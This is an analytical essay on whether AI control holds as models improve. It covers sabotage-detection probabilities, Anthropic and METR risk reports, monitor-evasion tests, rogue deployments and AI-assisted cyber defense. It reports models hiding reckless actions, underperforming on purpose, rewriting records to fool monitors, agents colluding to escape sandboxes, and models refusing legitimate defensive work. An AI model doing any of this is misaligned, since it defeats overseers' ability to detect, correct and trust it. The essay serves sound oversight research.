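Arguments that control works usually combine three claims: serious harm would take many actions, the model is unreliable over long sequences, and overseers may notice each action. Here the model is the attacker, so every extra action it needs helps the overseers.

Suppose a plan takes 100 actions. Each action works 98% of the time, overseers notice each one 2% of the time, and either a failure or an alert ends the plan. The plan then succeeds about 1.8% of the time. If the model becomes perfectly reliable, that rises to 13%, and detection is the only remaining protection. If the model also learns to act so discreetly that overseers notice only 0.2% of its actions, the plan succeeds 82% of the time.

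An overseer who once relied on the model making mistakes must therefore rely increasingly on noticing what it does. Anthropic's risk reports shifted in this way within a few months.

### Which claims carried the weight

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on the model's weak ability to deceive people during complex tasks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", based partly on claims that the model had limited reliability on complex tasks and limited ability on long ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, had a section headed "Limited capabilities in long-horizon software tasks".

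METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found several of its subclaims weak. METR's own confidence rested partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. A developer can't have that kind of evidence when it first decides to use a new model internally.

By April, Anthropic had removed the section on long software tasks. It wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task that serious sabotage requires, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The company generally stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities, except for its limited ability to act covertly and to succeed reliably without practice.

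Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the model its best-aligned so far, had found no sign of hidden goals, and had improved its monitoring. But the model was also much more capable, especially at software and security work, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and staff let it work with less supervision. It sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases apparently tried to cover this up. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

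The company had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought the errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of rigor would be too low for more capable models.

Some of the reassurance about Claude Mythos came from earlier models, which had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous goals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called this argument weak and noted that Anthropic had said much the same. The company gave the earlier models' record less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos was larger than between previous releases.

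### Many moderate and weak safeguards

The April report considers six routes to serious harm and rates how much each mitigating factor contributes to the case that the route is safe:

| Route to harm | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work on safety research on purpose, across many tasks | Moderate | Weak | Staff check its work: moderate. Training rewards good work: weak |
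| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate | Staff check its work: weak |
| Hiding flaws in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security tools: moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak | Better checks in future: weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Moderate | Weak | Limited damage if it succeeds: moderate. Security and blocking measures: weak |
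| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to use the copy for harm: moderate. Watching for unexplained computing: weak |

Anthropic rates 11 of these factors moderate, ten weak and none strong, so its case depends heavily on the layers failing independently.

However, the two most important layers share a weakness. Anthropic is fairly confident that its alignment tests would have exposed a dangerous model, because Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets, and that monitoring would catch sabotage, for much the same reason. Suppose each layer misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the layers were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide well enough to defeat both, they would both miss it about 6% of the time.

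Not all of the six routes require a long sequence of actions. Each piece of deliberately poor work is simple, though a model would have to do it often to have much effect. Anthropic warns that even one successful launch of an unmonitored copy could have serious consequences.

### How well models can hide

Anthropic's main evidence about models' ability to act covertly comes from tests in which a model must complete a secret side task while doing its assigned work. In one, SHADE-Arena, earlier models almost never succeeded unnoticed when they reasoned at length in writing, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. On a second test, which Anthropic considers closer to its real internal work, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setup.

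A model with a 3.8% success rate has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of completing three such tasks in a row, if they are independent. But a model that can choose when to act may do much better. When told to act only if it was confident of staying hidden, Mythos Preview attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts. At that rate, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 23. The same instruction lowered the model's success rate in the second test, so Anthropic suspects that the 35% result was a coincidence or that SHADE-Arena makes it unusually easy to judge the odds.

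The chance of being noticed also depends heavily on how the model attacks. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. The current version caught nearly all the attacks that a model had written and about three quarters of the strategies that a person had devised with moderate effort. It caught almost none of the attacks that used the person's best strategy, so no single value of d can describe a monitor like this.

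Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such a strategy, because the model knows little about the monitoring and gets no feedback from it. The company acknowledges that its safeguards therefore depend significantly on secrecy. In another test, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating to make them harder for the company's training monitors to detect. When the model had one try per record, the monitors still rated every case as severe. When it had up to 50 tries and feedback, it got about 40% of the cases below that threshold. Anthropic regards the second setup as unrealistically hard on the monitors, but the result suggests that extra tries weaken oversight mainly when the model can learn from them.

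### Whether a model would try more than once

Even a monitor that misses many attempts can be useful if the model keeps making them. Anthropic argues that a model that attacks once would probably attack again, because separate copies decide roughly independently whether to take each opportunity. Suppose there are n opportunities and the model attacks at each with probability q. The chance of exactly one attack is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when q is 1/n, where it approaches 37% as n grows. Even at that rate, the model attacks either never or at least twice about 63% of the time when n is large.

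The calculation is right, but it doesn't prove that one attack makes another likely. At that rate, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks more than once 26% of the time. So 58% of the cases with any attack contain only one. After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only if the model makes more than about 1.3 attacks on average.

That condition may well hold for a model with a general tendency toward sabotage, because a company gives its models a great many opportunities. It is less likely to hold for a model that misbehaves only in some rare situation. Anthropic also tested whether its models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Under realistic conditions they failed, typically by never performing it, which suggests that current models would struggle to ration their attacks.

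### An outside assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

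METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. Starting one may take relatively few actions, but sustaining one requires avoiding detection repeatedly. If overseers have a 10% chance of finding a rogue deployment each week, it has a 66% chance of lasting four weeks but only a 6% chance of lasting half a year.

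The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) restated the finding in June. The assessment predates Mythos 5, OpenAI's Astra models and the July 2026 incident, in which agents at OpenAI kept a joint operation going for days. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

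METR disclosed limits on its independence. Each company could redact its own non-public information or leave the exercise without any announcement, though none had the right to approve the public report. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It was reluctant to push back on redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These choices make the report more likely to understate problems than to exaggerate them.

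### From "very low" to "low"

In June, Anthropic (2026) still rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in August. The August report covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) goes through Anthropic's reasoning claim by claim. Anthropic's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Its central claim was now that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

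The August report also makes the argument about repeated attacks more explicit. The argument is that a model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times, many of those tries will happen where monitors are watching, the monitors will catch at least one, and Anthropic will then prevent the harm. This is also a chain, but here the overseers are the ones who need every step to hold. If each step holds 90% of the time given the ones before it, all four hold only 66% of the time.

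### When long sequences stop helping the overseers

A long plan gives overseers many chances to notice something, but only if they can see the actions. Much of Anthropic's monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, although the company has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning. It claims only that a model can't use its written reasoning to think through something it leaves out, so complex sabotage should be harder to carry out without writing about it. Simple sabotage may need no written reasoning.

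Training can also make the reasoning less informative. A technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, which could have taught the model to write reasoning that earned higher scores. Anthropic doesn't know whether this had a significant effect. The August report also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. While agents are unmonitored, taking more steps doesn't raise their risk of discovery.

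An action can be fully visible without looking suspicious, for example when a model does its job badly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on some safety research tasks.

Several monitors help much less if the same thing fools all of them. In April, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 both to monitor internal work and to review proposed code changes, so a blind spot in that model could affect both checks. A model used as a monitor might also misreport what it sees. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Anthropic found no such behavior in its own small tests, but warned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model had done most of the grading.

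One of Anthropic's exercises gives some evidence that the company's layers of safeguards have different weaknesses. Researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the behavior, but monitoring detected it.

Detection also has to lead to a response in time. Most of Anthropic's monitoring reviews actions after they have happened, so it is suitable only for damage that people can undo. Even a correct alert may not reach the researchers. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and monitors flagged both cases, but a later filter designed to pick out the gravest risks did not pass them on. Anthropic had not tested how well its follow-up investigations would expose a misaligned model.

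Staff may also see a warning sign and tolerate it. As thezvi argues, dangerous misbehavior may look no different from the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Anthropic described its models' attacks on real systems during security tests as misaligned but narrow, because the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout. That is reassuring about their goals, but a model can also cause harm while doing an ordinary task, with no long secret plan for overseers to interrupt.

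### Buying time, and knowing when it runs out

Defenders of control can reply that it lets developers use models they don't fully trust while they look for better ways to make models trustworthy, and that it was never meant to hold a model of unlimited ability. Developers can also study every attempt they catch. In April, Anthropic even suggested that if Mythos Preview tried to copy itself to an outside server, the benefit of catching it might outweigh the damage if it succeeded. The blogger rejects that reasoning for the stronger internal model in the August report, whose escape could be quite harmful.

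Extra time is useful only if safeguards improve faster than models do. In the original version of its *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April, Anthropic said it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later, it narrowed the claim to significant improvement on the kinds of failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

Control would be reaching its limit if models regularly completed hidden tasks unnoticed, or became good at choosing when to attempt them. Another sign would be an assessment like METR's finding that rogue deployments could survive a determined search. A third would be serious incidents coming to light by accident or in later reviews instead of through monitoring. This has already happened at Anthropic, which discovered its models' intrusions into real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

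Greater reliability can weaken control. Anthropic's staff check Mythos Preview's work partly because they know it makes mistakes. The company expects this safeguard to weaken as models improve and people have less reason to check.

Tests of covert ability may also fail to show its limit, because a model that is good at hiding its actions could hide that skill too. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for Mythos Preview, whose results on the secret side tasks fit the trend from earlier models. But in one test of research ability, the model submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

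Developers can avoid relying on a model's honesty by staging attacks themselves and counting how many reach a human reviewer. Anthropic placed records of five staged attacks among a day's ordinary activity, and the later filter forwarded four of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 28% to 99%. People also designed the attacks, so the test would overestimate how well the monitoring works if a model could devise better ones.

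## Whether defenders gain as much from cheaper work

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, though the argument about easier steps covers only the attacker's effort. A model that finds flaws for an intruder can also find them for the software's owner, sort through alerts, reconstruct a break-in and test a company's defenses. If AI sped up both sides equally, the odds at each hurdle in Lohn's race between intrusion and detection would not change.

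Defense also takes several steps, so how much defenders gain from AI depends mostly on the steps that stay slow. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and installed the fix on the affected machines. Suppose finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing it takes 14 and installing the fix everywhere takes 60, for a total of 104 days. If AI cuts the search to one day and changes nothing else, the total falls only to 75 days.

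### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing provides the largest public record of this gap. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them.

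Anthropic also searches open-source software, much of which depends on volunteer maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an early count of the results, and Anthropic (2026) published a later one:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
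| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reports still open in November would take almost four years, even if no new ones arrived. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Checking is also slow. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but had passed only 1,862 on to maintainers.

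The figures are rough. Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some November totals fell because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about flaws, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. Claude also rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was also suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its data. By either count of patches, most of the reported flaws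 remained unpatched.

Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is less capable than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. Patching speed may therefore depend more on who controls the code than on which model searches it.

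A patch also protects only those who install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, regardless of how many people have installed it.

*Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) points out that an attacker knows an attack works when it succeeds, but no equally cheap test proves that a defense holds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each run of a model has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. An attacker needs fewer than two runs on average to find a flaw. The program's owner needs about 750 runs for a 95% chance of finding all 100, and more if some flaws are harder to find than others. At the price per run of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, 750 runs would cost less than $15,000. Many companies could afford that, but they would still have to fix the 100 flaws.

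Fixing only some of the flaws can still help if an attacker has to combine several. If an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has ten, the attacker has 1,000 possible combinations. Ten fixes spread evenly over the three layers would leave 294, while ten fixes in the same layer would leave none. A defender who can't fix everything may do best to finish one layer first, provided the search has found all the flaws in it.

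### Reconstructing an attack

Reading is one task that AI has made much faster for defenders. During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and connections between those alerts revealed the break-in. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruders had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A person who spent one minute reviewing each action would need more than seven working weeks. Within hours, Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this would usually take days.

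When defenders reconstruct an attack quickly, the attacker keeps less progress after discovery. Lohn's model assumes that a defender can tell from the logs which hurdles have failed, and AI makes that assumption more realistic. The fast reconstruction did not stop this attack early, though, because the agents had already gained administrator access to several groups of machines. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

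Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

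Safeguards of this kind can therefore make a defender's work harder without hindering some attackers, who can use a model that lacks them. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but it did not take this as an argument against safeguards. Anthropic has a program that lets security professionals use its models without some of the restrictions, but a company that applies only after a break-in may lose time.

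Hugging Face observed that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones sooner, which leaves defenders with more evidence to interpret. Part of the time defenders save with AI-assisted analysis therefore goes to the extra work that AI-assisted attacks create.

### What OpenAI changed

Understanding an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and at OpenAI in June nobody did. In August, the company announced changes to its research systems. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the changes were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it had also found that its upcoming Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

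OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe most of the changes. They affect different quantities in the argument:

| Change | Quantity it alters |
|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes, and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to test them | Lowers the success chance per try |
| Separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider system | Increases the number of hurdles |
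| Removing or isolating services that many sandboxes share | Reduces shared dependence |
| Monitoring models' actions and written reasoning in more training and testing, and setting decoys | Raises the chance that a try triggers an alert |
| Pausing an activity after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Raises the chance that an alert leads to a response |
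| Removing shared credentials, and locking away the research model that had learned to cooperate | Reduces kept progress |

Removing shared services closes the route the agents used in July. Agents also keep less of their progress, because they lose a place to leave messages.

OpenAI also trains its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. This mainly reduces the number of tries, because fewer agents attempt to escape. Cotra considers such changes essential. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called securing only the test environments a "losing battle", arguing that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. On her view, a stronger sandbox lowers p only until a better model raises it again.

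OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it comes from testing the monitor on a known incident, and an alert alone was not enough in June. The rule about pausing may matter more. In the earlier example with 15 hurdles, an attacker succeeds 26% of the time if one alert in ten leads to a response. If half of the alerts do, the attacker succeeds 0.3% of the time, with no change in how sensitive the alarms are.

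These protections are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. If computing became ten times cheaper, monitoring the same work would cost a tenth as much, but it would still add about 20% to the cost of that work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

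Stopping valuable work still costs money, and AI may increase that cost by making the work more valuable. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and an escape would cost $10 million. A pause that reliably prevents the escape is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. A company that follows this rule may have to accept up to 99 needless pauses for each useful one. AI can reduce the cost of these pauses by identifying false alarms sooner, but someone still has to be willing to stop the run when the evidence is unclear.

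### The long run and the transition

Carlini and colleagues, who tested Mythos Preview, expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defense. The researchers likewise expect developers to use AI to fix flaws before releasing new code. They warn that the transition may still be "tumultuous".

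Dan Lahav, the head of the security company Irregular, puts more weight on that transition. In *The End-State Fallacy*, he argues that the eventual balance is a poor guide to the next few years, because AI is currently increasing attackers' abilities faster than defenders' capacity. Lahav has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells security services, but Glasswing's backlog fits it.

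Schneier has made both kinds of prediction. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025), he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that defenders can no longer count on having time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known. They also outlined four overlapping phases, which they called speculation, in which defense might catch up. AI would first help specialists find flaws, and organizations would then make the search a routine part of operations. Next, software makers would find and repair flaws continuously before release. Finally, users' own AI agents would repair their software without waiting for its maker.

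The last phase would remove much of the delay in repair, but a fix may be wrong or incompatible with other software, and it is unclear who would be liable for any resulting damage. In an interview with Google Cloud, Schneier said that a software maker would not like a customer to modify its product every other day. He added that being vulnerable can be cheaper than being secure, which he regards as an economic problem. He still expects defense and patching to become as automated as attacks.

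These positions differ mainly in what they assume about the speed of repair. Suppose a widely used program contains 1,000 flaws that AI could find. Its developers add ten a week and fix five, so the total grows. If AI catches eight of the ten new flaws before release, the total falls by three a week. Defenders win in the long run, but they need more than six years to clear the old flaws. If developers could also fix 22 a week instead of five, they would need less than a year. The six-year case fits the warning about a dangerous transition, and the case of less than a year fits the hope that the transition will be short.

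Slow installation can delay the benefit further, and in the meantime the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a fix into a working attack, and the slowest users take 60 days to install it. Those users are exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten that period. Users would have to install the fix within 31 days to bring the exposure back to 30.

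Many organizations would struggle to gain as much as attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely heavily on old software, have few security staff and find it hard to follow good practice. The paper accepts that AI may let some well-equipped companies prove their software correct, but argues that most organizations are not in that position. The balance could therefore shift toward defenders on average while these organizations become less safe.

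Defenders could benefit from sharing the flaws they find. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that when one defender's AI finds a flaw, the discovery can quickly reach everyone who uses the software. An attacker's discovery benefits fewer people if attackers don't cooperate. But the essay leaves open how much attackers will cooperate, how many flaws exist, and whether AI will find the subtle ones.

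Defenders also benefit if different models find the same flaws, because each fix then removes a flaw that attackers would have found too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests some overlap between searches, but the sample is too small to show how much.

### Adding a layer, strengthening one or resetting sooner

A defender with limited money and patience has to choose where to spend them. Consider an attacker who faces five equally difficult hurdles and keeps progress between tries. Each failed try has a 5% chance of leading the defender to remove the attacker and repair every hurdle. The table shows the attacker's chance of passing all the hurdles before that happens, for a weaker attacker who passes each hurdle on 20% of tries and a stronger one who does so on 50%:

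| Change to the defense | Weaker attacker succeeds | Stronger attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 78% |
| Add a sixth hurdle of the same kind | 33% | 75% |
| Halve the success chance per try at one hurdle | 33% | 72% |
| Double the chance that a failed try leads to removal | 19% | 62% |
| Reset all the hurdles after every ten tries | 7% | 73% |
| Lower the success chance at one hurdle to 1% per try for both attackers | 8% | 14% |

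Adding another mediocre hurdle does little against either attacker. Doubling detection does more because it affects every hurdle. Regular resets work well against the weaker attacker, who rarely gets five successes in ten tries, but the stronger attacker often finishes before the next reset. A defense that is worth the effort now can therefore stop being worthwhile as AI improves.

The last change remains the most effective against a stronger attacker because the improved hurdle is close to a hard barrier, and general skill doesn't help the attacker pass it. Even with a one in five chance that a flaw in this hurdle lets everyone through, the stronger attacker would succeed only about 28% of the time. But making a hurdle this strong usually requires more work or sacrifice than the other changes. For a test environment, it might mean disconnecting it completely from the internet and giving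 up tasks that need a connection.

The other options also burden people who aren't attacking. Legitimate users have to pass an extra password check every day, and a reset every ten tries may destroy honest work along with an intruder's progress. Catching more attacks brings more false alarms unless detection also becomes more accurate. But a defender who now responds to only half of the alerts from real attacks can double the chance of removing an attacker by responding to all of them, without installing anything. More work then has to stop while someone investigates.
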